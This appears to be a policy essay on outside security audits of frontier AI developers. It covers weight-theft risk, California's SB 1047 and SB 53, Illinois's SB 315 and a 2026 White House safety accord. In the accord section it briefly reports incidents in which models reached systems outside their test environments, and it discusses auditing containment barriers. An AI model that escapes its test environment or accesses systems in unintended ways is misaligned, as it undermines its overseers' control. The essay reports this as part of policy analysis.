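DSIT cites 2022 insurance figures in which certified organisations made 80 per cent fewer claims than others with the same policy, and Anne W puts the reduction at 92 per cent. Certified organisations may have been more careful to begin with, so the certificate may not explain the whole difference. The figures are also weak evidence for outside auditing, because the basic certificate rests on a self-assessment that a certifier reviews. In the year to February 2024, fewer than a third of certified organisations also held the version with independent testing. Claims data also leave out spying that an organisation never notices.

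This is good evidence that basic controls prevent ordinary attacks, and some evidence that they would hinder a state, but it doesn't show that a state would give up. An intelligence service that finds the old password changed can use an undisclosed flaw or recruit an employee. This takes more effort and risks exposing secret methods, so for a routine operation the service may choose an easier target, but a frontier developer may be too valuable to pass over. DSIT states that Cyber Essentials does not address advanced, targeted attacks. *Mind the security gap*, research at the University of Strathclyde, reports that some well-known British victims held the certificate when attackers broke in, though a few such cases prove little when so many organisations are certified.

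Basic audits are most useful where basic controls are missing, and frontier developers may still lack some of them. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier companies were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3. This is one person's estimate, and she acknowledged that nobody states it publicly. A more demanding certificate does not guarantee that an organisation has the basic controls. Among 53 organisations in DSIT's survey that held ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42 per cent said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, and some of the missing controls may have been in parts of the organisation that the certificate did not cover.

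### What a failed audit shows

A failed audit can be informative even when a passed one is not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one developer in five could resist an attack by a state, and that 99 per cent of those developers would pass a certain audit, as would 90 per cent of the rest. If a developer passes, the chance that it could resist such an attack rises only from 20 to about 22 per cent. If it fails, the chance drops to about 2 per cent. The same thing happens whenever an audit is easy to pass and developers with strong security almost never fail it.

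Audits are therefore useful for ruling companies out. A developer that can't list its copies of the weights, or doesn't require multifactor authentication, has little basis for claiming it could withstand an attack by a state. RAND offers its benchmarks partly to help identify companies that consistently fall short of what experts expect at a given security level.

Herley's argument is also a reason for some caution in interpreting failed audits. To disprove the claim that a control is necessary, one would need a system known to be secure without it, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. Lists of controls therefore grow as new attacks appear, but no observation can justify removing a control. Herley mentions that he used a six-letter password at a large online retailer for 15 years without trouble. The reason a developer failed an audit matters more than the verdict, since the missing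 control might make no difference to a spy, or the developer might achieve the same protection in another way.

### The facts an auditor can establish

Auditors can answer several questions that bear directly on resistance, even to state-level attackers, and most of these concern how exposed the weights are. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who says that with a persistent attacker, "the attack surface is the vulnerability". The attack surface is everything an intruder can reach and try to exploit. If Dowd is right, an auditor learns more about resistance by counting the people and machines that can reach the weights than by confirming that a policy exists.

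| What an auditor can check | RAND's benchmark | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How many people can make copies of the weights | 20 at SL3 | Whether one of them works for a foreign state |
| How many can run their own code on the weights, with limited output | 100 at SL3 | Whether an intruder controls their accounts |
| Whether outside services can reach the weights | None at SL3 | Whether a supplier's equipment contains a hidden back door |
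| How fast the company installs critical updates | Two days on staff devices and seven on production systems at SL3 | Flaws for which no update exists |
| How much data can leave the machines that hold the weights | For example, 5 per cent of the weights' size per year at SL4 | How much of the model a thief needs |

An auditor can inspect the hardware that limits outgoing data and confirm that no more than 5 per cent of the weights' size can leave in a year. At that rate, copying the full model over the network would take 20 years. But RAND warns that a thief might be content with a compressed copy. If the developer stores each weight in 16 bits and the thief keeps only 4, the time falls to five years. If a quarter of that compressed copy is enough to be dangerous, it falls to 15 months. The auditor's measurement is the same in each case, but the level of protection depends on how much of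 the model a thief needs, which she may not be qualified to judge.

Experts also disagree about how much the number of people with access to model weights matters. Some told RAND that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a large reduction unnecessary or unworkable. An auditor who reports that 20 people can copy the weights gives both groups a fact they can use to judge the developer's security, which a certificate alone would not do.

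The uncertainties in the table's last column are mostly about the attacker. Inspecting a developer's systems cannot reveal which undisclosed flaws a foreign intelligence service knows about or which engineers it has approached. A friendly government may know some of this from its own spying, but a private auditor normally has no access to it.

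## How the audit requirement left California's bills

California legislators have twice written a yearly outside audit into a bill on frontier AI, and neither requirement became law. In 2024, they passed SB 1047 with the audit requirement intact, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Legislators removed the requirement from SB 53, the 2025 bill that became the state's disclosure law.

### From self-certification to a yearly audit

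Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 at first relied mainly on developers' own declarations. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a "limited duty exemption" in the early text. A developer could escape most of the bill's duties by certifying that a model had no hazardous capabilities, but it had to make this judgment before training, when there was no model to test. Developers without the exemption had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that they complied with the bill. Outside auditors appeared only in an optional accreditation scheme.

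In June 2024 the committee removed the exemption and made audits compulsory. From 1 January 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a model covered by the bill.

More amendments followed in August. Calvin summarised them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments removed the perjury penalty and a planned state office for frontier models, and replaced the yearly certification with a "statement of compliance" to the Attorney General. But they made the rules for auditors stricter. Under the earlier text, the state would only have issued guidance to auditors. The amended bill required the Government Operations Agency to write binding regulations, and it allowed the Attorney General to seek civil penalties against auditors who knowingly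 made material misrepresentations.

The start date for yearly audits also changed. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* reported in mid-August that they would begin in 2028, but the text that the Assembly passed on 28 August and the Senate passed a day later set the date at 1 January 2026. Calvin's summary does not mention this change. The final text dropped the June version's requirement that a developer obtain an auditor's certificate before releasing a model.

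### What SB 1047's auditor would have had to judge

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required developers to have reasonable protections against unauthorised access, appropriate to the model's risks, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". It defined an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources who can attack in several ways, including physically and by deception. That description fits the state services in RAND's OC4 and OC5 classes.

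The auditor would have had to assess compliance with the whole section, including this duty, and so judge whether the developer's defences were reasonable given such attackers. Neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 requires an auditor to do that. "Reasonable" is a much weaker standard than guaranteed security, and honest auditors could have disagreed about what it required. But an auditor could hardly have approved a developer that had planned only for criminals.

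Developers also had to write their safety and security protocols in objective terms, with enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them. This would have worked against the incentive to be vague that the SolarWinds ruling and SB 53 both create. The auditor was entitled to unredacted material, and the audit report had to list any instances of noncompliance and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then had to publish a redacted copy of the report and give the Attorney General the full one on request.

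The clause had weaknesses. The agency's regulations under the bill were not due until 1 January 2027, so the first year's auditors might have had little to follow except "best practices". The paragraph on auditors' penalties cited the wrong provision, apparently by mistake, although a knowing misrepresentation would still have counted as an intentional violation. After the August amendments, developers would have faced civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so a developer that failed to hire an auditor would probably have paid no penalty. The Attorney General could have asked a court to order compliance, but Calvin describes the bar for such an order as high.

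### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted long passages of his veto message, none of which mention audits. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller models became just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on empirical evidence. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

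Audits were not prominent in the public campaign against the bill either. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) urged a veto on the grounds that the bill was premature, duplicated federal work and would harm open-source AI and small businesses. It did not mention auditors. A year later the Consumer Technology Association (2025), a trade group, told Newsom that SB 1047's problems had included the feasibility, scope and privacy risks of outside audits. Some companies probably disliked the audit clause in 2024, but there is no good evidence that it caused the veto.

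### The clause returns in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a working group of academics and policy experts, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. In its June 2025 final report, the group backed outside scrutiny. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the group as calling third-party risk assessment "essential", because developers alone cannot fully understand such fast-changing technology. The group argued that outsiders are more numerous, more varied in background, and independent. It also thought verified disclosures could push companies to compete on safety and might reduce a careful company's exposure to lawsuits.

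The group had in mind thousands of people testing models for risks, which is not quite the same as a yearly compliance audit. It valued these testers' lack of "commercial and contractual entanglement" with developers and distinguished them from the contractors developers already hired. An auditor hired by a developer looks more like one of those contractors. The committee nevertheless relied on the group's advice when it added an audit clause to SB 53 on 16 July 2025. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that the committee approved the amended bill with no votes against.

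| Text | Start of audits | What the auditor would assess | Who would see the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 amendments | 2028 | Compliance with the bill, before use or release | The state's frontier model office would accredit the auditor, who would issue a certificate |
| SB 1047, final text | 2026 | Yearly compliance with the bill, including its security duty | The public, with redactions, and the Attorney General in full on request |
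| SB 53, July 2025 amendments | 2030 | Yearly compliance with the developer's own protocol | The Attorney General, in a high-level summary |

The SB 53 audit would have provided much weaker evidence about security than SB 1047's. Its auditor would have checked whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its own safety and security protocol. If a developer had promised only modest protection for its weights and delivered it, the auditor would have had nothing to report. The audit team would have needed an expert in corporate compliance and a technical expert in AI model safety, but not an expert in computer security. The state could have fined an auditor at most $10,000 for breaking the rules.

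One well-designed part of the clause also required the auditor to report any passage in the protocol that was too unclear for her to tell whether the developer had followed it. If a developer had promised that its weights were "highly protected", she could have told it that nobody could check the claim. The Attorney General would probably have heard about it too, since the summary had to present the audit's outcome fairly.

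### The arguments over compulsory audits

Most of the detailed objections to compulsory audits come from letters about other California bills. AB 1018 concerned automated systems that help decide matters such as hiring, lending and housing. AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors, and SB 503 dealt with AI in health care. The Consumer Technology Association objected to SB 53's audit clause in August 2025, but only in a few sentences. It called the resulting regime "unworkable" and repeated its complaints about feasibility, scope and privacy without explaining them.

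Opponents often objected that there was no agreed way to audit AI. Writing about AB 1405, the Business Software Alliance (2025), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, said that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and sufficient resources. The California Chamber of Commerce (2025) complained that AB 1018 would force companies to use auditors who had no standards to meet and no liability for their mistakes.

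SB 1047's binding regulations and penalties were one answer to this, and AB 1405 was another. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, auditors would have had to enrol with the state and give details of their protocols before conducting any audit required by state law. The Business Software Alliance opposed that bill too, arguing that California should leave standards to international bodies such as ISO.

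The objection has some merit for audits of a model's fairness or its potential to cause a catastrophe. It is weaker for security audits, because ISO 27001 and the defence department's 110 requirements already exist, although neither was written to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing model weights. It barely applies to the clause in SB 53, because the auditor would have used the developer's own protocol as the standard.

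Opponents also said there were too few auditors. In a coalition letter on AB 1018, TechNet (2025) called the industry "virtually non-existent". The California Chamber of Commerce thought there might be only one firm that could do what the bill required. Miller (2025), in *California AI bill could jumpstart audit industry, but big tech isn't happy*, counted a handful of firms that audited automated-decision tools.

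The privacy committee accepted that the market was immature and chose 2030 to give it four years to grow. It argued that part of a government's job is to help useful markets develop. The number of auditors needed also depends on how many companies must be audited. AB 1018 would have reached businesses of every size in every industry, but the San Francisco Public Press counted only five Bay Area companies that SB 53 covers in its final form: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. If each audit took ten people six months, five companies would need the equivalent of 25 full-time auditors, far fewer than the defence department's programme would have required.

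On cost, the California Chamber of Commerce predicted that a mandate would let the few existing auditors charge inflated fees, which businesses would pass on to consumers. The Consumer Technology Association made a similar point about hospitals and small health providers under SB 503. These worries are reasonable for a clinic, but less so for a frontier developer. A $2 million audit would be 2 per cent of revenue for a company at the $100 million threshold in the July text of SB 53, and 0.4 per cent at the $500 million threshold that replaced it. Raising the threshold therefore removed much of the cost problem, but legislators still dropped the audits.

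For model weights, the most serious objection to audits is that they could expose secrets. TechNet warned that audits under AB 1018 would force developers to risk giving competitors, "if not foreign adversaries", access to highly sensitive information. SB 53's clause kept the audit summaries out of public records but, unlike the defence department's rules for the firms that certify its contractors, did not require auditors to meet a security standard themselves. The state could have fixed this by adding such a requirement.

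The need for secrecy can also be an argument for auditors. In a letter on the July text of SB 53, which did not yet include the audit clause, a coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce compared publishing security details to a bank posting the locations of its cameras online. If publication is too dangerous, the obvious alternative is to show the details to a vetted outsider. The Chamber also rejected outside review in its letter on AB 1018 and asked for self-assessment.

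TechNet wrote in the AB 1018 letter that developers were "fully competent" to assess themselves. The privacy committee had already rejected full self-assessment for large AI developers in its July analysis of SB 53, comparing it to letting students grade their own exams and expecting complete honesty. Even honest self-assessments can be wrong, as when some defence contractors sincerely decided that they did not need a required safeguard.

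### Who removed the clause, and why

SB 53 lost its audit clause in late August or early September 2025. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published in early September, reported that the clause had gone "last week". The removal therefore probably dates to 29 August, when the bill came out of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides in private which bills go forward. The 5 September text, which contained many further changes, had no audit clause.

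The best evidence of why the audit requirement was dropped is the privacy committee's September analysis, which says the bill had been narrowed in several ways "to address opposition concerns" and lists the omission of independent audits first. The committee did not say whose concerns these were or which objection had persuaded anyone.

Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He added that Anthropic had given technical assistance and that Wiener had held talks with TechNet. Wiener said on 17 September that he could not recall many of the details. No one in the Capitol took responsibility for the changes. When the newspaper asked Wiener's staff why the amendments were made and who made individual edits, a spokesperson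 said they were "unable to answer these questions".

Any more specific explanation is inference. The Consumer Technology Association's letter attacking the clause reached Newsom about two and a half weeks before the clause was removed, which is consistent with successful lobbying but does not establish it. Wiener had already lost one bill to a veto, and the governor's office took part in the talks, so he may have given up the audits to secure a signature. I think that is probably part of the explanation, but no participant has confirmed it.

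Despite the concession, the main trade groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, still opposed the bill in the September analysis unless Wiener amended it further, though the committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Anthropic supported the bill without audits, and its letter praised SB 53 for applying the working group's principle of "trust but verify" through disclosure. Transformer judged that without audits the bill was more "trust" than "verify", because enforcement would depend mostly on employees who chose to speak up.

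So far, deleting the audit clause has not prevented any audits, since none would have been due before 2030. The veto of SB 1047 had a more immediate effect, because that bill's audits would have started in January 2026. But the 2030 date was also meant to give firms a reason to train auditors in the meantime, and the deletion removed that reason. The September amendments also weakened voluntary audits by dropping a provision in the July text that would have barred developers from using contracts to stop outside assessors from reporting violations to the Attorney General. The privacy committee notes that auditors and red-teamers have no whistleblower protection under the final version.

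### New York's RAISE Act and a later California bill

It is less clear whether New York's RAISE Act lost a similar clause. In July 2025 the privacy committee wrote that the Act required independent audits, and called this arguably the most significant difference from SB 53. The Consumer Technology Association also believed that the New York bill required them. However, the committee's footnote cited a particular amended print of the bill, which may not be the text that New York's legislature passed. In September, when SB 53 no longer had an audit clause, the committee compared the two bills again and did not list audits among the differences. The committee would probably have listed them if the Act still required them, so the clause had probably been removed, but the comparison does not prove this.

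California legislators returned to the subject in 2026 with SB 813, a bill on "independent verification organizations" for AI. In an August letter, the Business Software Alliance welcomed amendments that removed a proposed state commission on AI standards. The same amendments made clear that a developer could build, release and run an AI system without hiring a verification organization or undergoing an audit. By then, Illinois had made audits compulsory.

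## Illinois's audit law and the White House accord of 2026

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), an alert from the law firm Skadden, describes the requirement as unique to Illinois, so New York's RAISE Act evidently became law without an audit clause. In September, six AI companies promised at the White House to hire outside auditors too. Illinois, unlike the White House, can fine a developer that breaks its promises, but under both arrangements the developer largely decides what it promises.

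### Who must hire an auditor, and when

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to the same companies as the main duties in California's SB 53, with the same thresholds of 10^26 training operations and $500 million in yearly revenue. It counts the computing power used to refine a model as well as the power used in the original training run. If Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, used 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to refine it, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would bring the model under the law. If a more efficient method later let Larkfield build a better model with 9 × 10^25 operations, its framework would not have to cover that model, even though it would be a more attractive target for a foreign intelligence service.

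The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a frontier AI framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. The audit duty begins 90 days after a company first qualifies, if that date is later. A developer must then "annually retain" an auditor. The Act sets no deadline for completing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or beyond.

### What the auditor examines

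The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Act, which includes the duties to write, publish and follow a framework, to publish a report with each new model, and to send summaries to the state of the risks from using models internally. The duty to report safety incidents and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check those.

Section 10 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with their frameworks. Like California's law, it makes an exception for reasonable good-faith mistakes. The auditor therefore has to compare some of the developer's public statements with what it does. In the SolarWinds case, that comparison came only after the attack, in a lawsuit that never reached trial.

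The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have "demonstrated competence". The only expertise the Act names is in the safety of frontier models, and an audit firm can meet that condition if it has experience hiring such experts as contractors. Competence arguably includes computer security, since the framework has to deal with the protection of weights, but an accounting firm with two AI safety researchers on contract could make a plausible bid. The auditing standards would be of limited help because they cover how to gather evidence and form an opinion, not how well a developer should protect its weights.

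The Act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for her work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. But the developer may require her to read them on its premises and may forbid her to take notes or copies. These terms partly address the objection trade groups raised in California, that audits would expose secrets to competitors or foreign governments. They also make her work harder, because she cannot take the access log away to show a colleague who knows more about intrusions, though she could watch Larkfield's staff run a check on every entry.

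The Act does not provide for a penetration test. An auditor who wanted to try bypassing the approval software herself would have to persuade the developer, or eventually a court, that the software counted as "materials" and that her test was reasonably necessary.

### What counts as substantial compliance

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. The Act does not define substantial compliance, and the auditor's professional background may affect how she interprets it.

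Suppose Larkfield's framework promises to encrypt every copy of its unreleased weights, and the auditor finds that 57 of 60 copies are encrypted. An auditor trained on financial accounts, where an error of a few per cent is often immaterial, might report substantial compliance. A security specialist would probably object, because a thief needs only one of the three unencrypted copies.

The report must also explain the auditor's method, name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. A reader could learn from the method whether the auditor sampled 25 accesses or checked all 2,000.

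Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove whatever it needs to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions. Findings about the security of model weights are among those it is most likely to remove.

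State officials may ask for access to the report, but under the Act they too receive it "with redactions". California's SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General the full text on request. The Illinois legislators exempted unredacted reports from freedom-of-information requests, so they seem to have expected officials to obtain some anyway, perhaps through litigation.

### Penalties

The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer violates the law if it fails to have an audit done, breaks its own framework or makes a forbidden false statement. A critical audit report is not itself a violation, but the Attorney General could learn from it about broken promises that would otherwise become known only through an employee.

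The maximum penalty is small for companies of this size. If an audit cost $2 million, a developer that skipped the first one would save $1 million even after paying the full penalty. Skipping a second audit could cost it $3 million, which would erase that saving, and a company that sells to banks and governments would probably not want the publicity. The Act has no penalty for auditors who do poor work or misrepresent their findings, although both of California's abandoned clauses included one.

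### How Larkfield could pass without planning for spies

The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Like California's law, the Illinois law does not specify which attackers the developer must defend against and sets no minimum level of protection. The term "unreleased model weights" is also open to interpretation. It most naturally means any weights the developer has not published, including those of a model that customers use over the internet, but a developer could read it more narrowly to cover only models it has not yet launched.

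Suppose Larkfield's framework contains this passage: "We protect unreleased weights against criminal groups and dishonest employees. Two people approve each access, we encrypt every copy, and we review access rights each quarter. We do not design our defences to withstand a foreign intelligence service."

The auditor first confirms that the framework covers all ten subjects and that Larkfield has published it. She has a computer check every access in the past year and finds that each had two approvals. She compares Larkfield's inventory of copies with its storage systems, and every copy she finds is encrypted. She asks for the four quarterly reviews and learns that one was six weeks late because the engineer responsible had left. She records the delay, recommends that Larkfield appoint a deputy, and concludes that Larkfield has substantially complied.

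Her conclusion would be correct. Larkfield did what it said it would do, but a state-level attacker who took over both approvers' laptops could still copy the weights. If Larkfield had instead promised to stop "all attackers", the auditor would have had reason to question the claim, and the Attorney General might have had a case. Larkfield is thus better off under the Act for having promised less. Customers and legislators could at least learn from the published framework that Larkfield had planned no defence against spies, unless Larkfield redacted that sentence on cybersecurity grounds.

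The Act's definition of catastrophic risk might support a tougher reading. It includes some risks from a developer's "storage" of a model, such as the risk that the model will help someone make a biological weapon that kills more than 50 people. If a foreign intelligence service could steal such a model and use it that way, the auditor could argue that a framework has to address that theft. But the Act requires Larkfield only to describe its approach, and Larkfield could answer that its approach is to accept the risk, much as a company can under ISO 27001. The argument also would not cover theft by a state that wanted the model for economic advantage or ordinary intelligence work, because neither fits the Act's definition of catastrophic risk.

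### Whether the review of internal controls changes the result

The auditor must check compliance and provide "a detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has given senior staff the responsibility and power to carry out its policies. How much this assessment adds to the compliance check depends on what "internal controls" means.

Levi and colleagues take it to mean compliance controls, the routines a company uses to make sure it follows its own rules. On that reading, the auditor might report that Larkfield's head of security cannot delay a product launch, or that nobody checks whether staff have fixed the problems they find. These findings are useful because a company with such weaknesses is likely to break its promises, but they would not show whether the promises were adequate.

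The words could also cover the safeguards around the weights. An auditor who read them that way might report that 400 people could copy Larkfield's weights, compared with RAND's SL3 benchmark of 20, and that the approval system would fail if an intruder controlled two laptops. Readers would learn much more about Larkfield's resistance to spies from those details than from the finding of substantial compliance.

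Larkfield would pass under either reading. The Act requires an assessment of the controls but sets no standard for how good they must be, and a weak control that matches the framework is not a violation. Larkfield could also redact the number 400 by arguing that it would help attackers. The broader reading would mainly benefit Larkfield's board and any state official who obtained the full report. Because the state has not issued rules on what the assessment must contain, a developer could avoid the broader reading by writing the narrower one into its auditor's contract.

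### Why Illinois legislators agreed

LegiScan's record of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026), shows that it passed very quickly after sitting idle since April 2025. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, filed the first of four amendments on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it by 110 to none six days later. California's legislators, by contrast, had spent months on each of their audit clauses.

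Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of SB 315, had already proposed audits of large frontier developers in another bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. The Democratic speaker of the House, Emanuel "Chris" Welch, and the Republican leaders of the House and Senate, Tony McCombie and John Curran, also became sponsors of SB 315.

According to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, legislators modelled the bill on the California and New York laws and hoped to advance a national standard that they felt the federal government had failed to provide. The companies the bill covered already had to write a framework for California, so the audit was the main new expense. Few companies would have to pay for one, probably the same handful that SB 53 covers, so hospitals, banks and small businesses in Illinois had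 little reason to object.

The bill also gave developers much of what California's opponents of audits had asked for. Developers could write their own standard, control how the auditor handled secret material and wait until 2028. The bill's modest demands and quick passage, which left critics little time to organise, probably help to explain the lopsided vote. LegiScan records only one divided House vote, 66 to 29 on 25 May, and it was on suspending a procedural rule. None of these votes is good evidence of what the AI companies thought of the audit clause.

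Loyalty to the national parties did not decide the matter either. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. Pritzker, a Democrat, said at the signing that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation because many were "captive to special interests", the Springfield Business Journal reported. Yet the state's Republican senators wrote on their website that the law sets standards for safety, transparency and accountability at some of the leading AI companies (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026).

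The law may have effects well outside Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have created a de facto national standard, because developers offer their models in all of them. Illinois's law alone may be enough to set such a standard for audits. The framework it requires must cover a developer's frontier models wherever they run, so an auditor would have reason to ask about weights in any data centre.

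### What six companies signed at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Trump has told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the accord to a series of incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which models reached systems outside their test environments.

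The companies made four commitments. First, each company will have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. Second, an internal team will check that the controls work and that any problems are fixed. Third, according to the text in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company will bring in "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". Fourth, an independent board committee will oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the external auditors or evaluators.

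The accord has no legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

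The accord itself had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed to some with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold the first meeting of its board committee. The list of companies now names Elon Musk's SpaceX in place of xAI, which he also runs. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report by the news site Semafor that still describes the accord as "nonbinding".

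Under these dates, a company may hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor is supposed to apply. This could help if the auditor pointed out vague wording while the company could still change it. But the company will know who its auditor is when it writes the standards, and it has no deadline for allowing the audit to be completed. A signatory could keep every dated promise by the end of January before an auditor has tested any of its controls.

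### Whether the accord covers theft of weights

None of the clauses that the press has quoted mentions theft of model weights. The first commitment lists cybersecurity, along with biosecurity and chemical threats, as an area in which companies should monitor their models' abilities. The obvious meaning is that a company should know how well its model can hack, rather than how secure its own systems are. An auditor who worked from that text could approve every control without asking who can copy the weights.

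The same commitment requires companies to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This could bring part of weight security into the audit. To check that a model cannot get out of its test environment, an auditor would examine the barriers around that environment, including its network connections and the credentials stored inside it. Some of those barriers would also slow a person trying to steal the weights, but they would do little against an engineer with permission to copy the weights or a spy using that engineer's account.

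Amazon and Microsoft, whose data centres host other developers' models, did not sign the accord. An auditor hired by a developer might examine the developer's access controls but have no right to inspect the hosting company's buildings or staff.

The government is better placed to think about espionage. Stan reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. His agencies know more about foreign attackers than any private auditor does. The companies have not yet settled their minimum standards, so the task force could still ask them to include the protection of model weights and to say which attackers they expect to stop, though the companies would be free to refuse.

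| | Illinois law | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | All that meet the thresholds | Six that signed |
| When the audit duty starts | 1 January 2028 | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| What the auditor judges | Substantial compliance with section 10, including the developer's own framework | Whether the company's controls operate as intended |
| Security of weights | One subject in the framework, with no named attacker | Not mentioned in the quoted clauses |
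| Who receives the findings | The developer, then the public and state officials with redactions | A committee of the company's board |
| Penalty for having no audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | None |

The accord brings in auditors a year earlier than Illinois does. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before the law requires one, and the auditors hired under the accord could carry it out. Nobody could punish a developer for never hiring an auditor under the accord, but state law may give the accord a little force. The Illinois ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk has no separate start date, so it should apply from January 2027. A large developer could then face a penalty in Illinois if it falsely announced that its White House auditor had found its controls against biological misuse to be working.

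### What a federal law could replace

Congress is also considering proposals for outside verification, including the FRONTIER Act bill and a draft Great American AI Act. A federal law could end the Illinois audit by explicitly overriding state rules. If it did not override them, section 17 of the Illinois Act would determine whether developers could follow the federal scheme instead.

Under section 17, the state's emergency management agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative. The federal text must have incident-reporting standards at least roughly as strict as Illinois's, aim to address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way, and require comparable independent audits. The accord is unlikely to qualify because none of its four commitments sets a standard for reporting incidents, but more detailed federal guidance developed from it might.

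A developer that chose the federal alternative would have to declare this to the agency, and any later failure to meet the federal standard would violate the Illinois Act. Illinois could therefore fine a developer for not following federal guidance that the federal government had no power to enforce.

However, the switch might weaken scrutiny of how developers protect model weights. Section 17 requires the federal audits to cover a developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and its incident reporting, but does not require them to cover cybersecurity. Larkfield's auditor under the Illinois scheme would at least check that two people had approved each access to the weights, while an auditor under an approved federal scheme might not check the access log at all.

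## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

Illinois and the White House accord both leave each developer to hire its own auditor. An outside audit improves on self-attestation only if the auditor is free to report bad news, but an auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to soften it.

### Why a client-paid auditor may go easy

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, pays an audit firm $2 million a year. In the third year, the auditors find that engineers have been bypassing the two-person rule for access to the weights. The partner in charge expects to keep Larkfield as a client for five more years, but thinks a harsh report would raise the chance of losing it immediately by 30 percentage points. The harsh report would cost her firm about $3 million in expected fees (0.3 × 5 × $2 million). She can avoid that loss without lying if she calls the lapses isolated and accepts Larkfield's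 assurance that they have stopped.

There are only a handful of frontier developers to audit, so her firm would struggle to replace Larkfield as a client. A competitor could also win the work by being known as lenient.

Reputable firms face this pressure too. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

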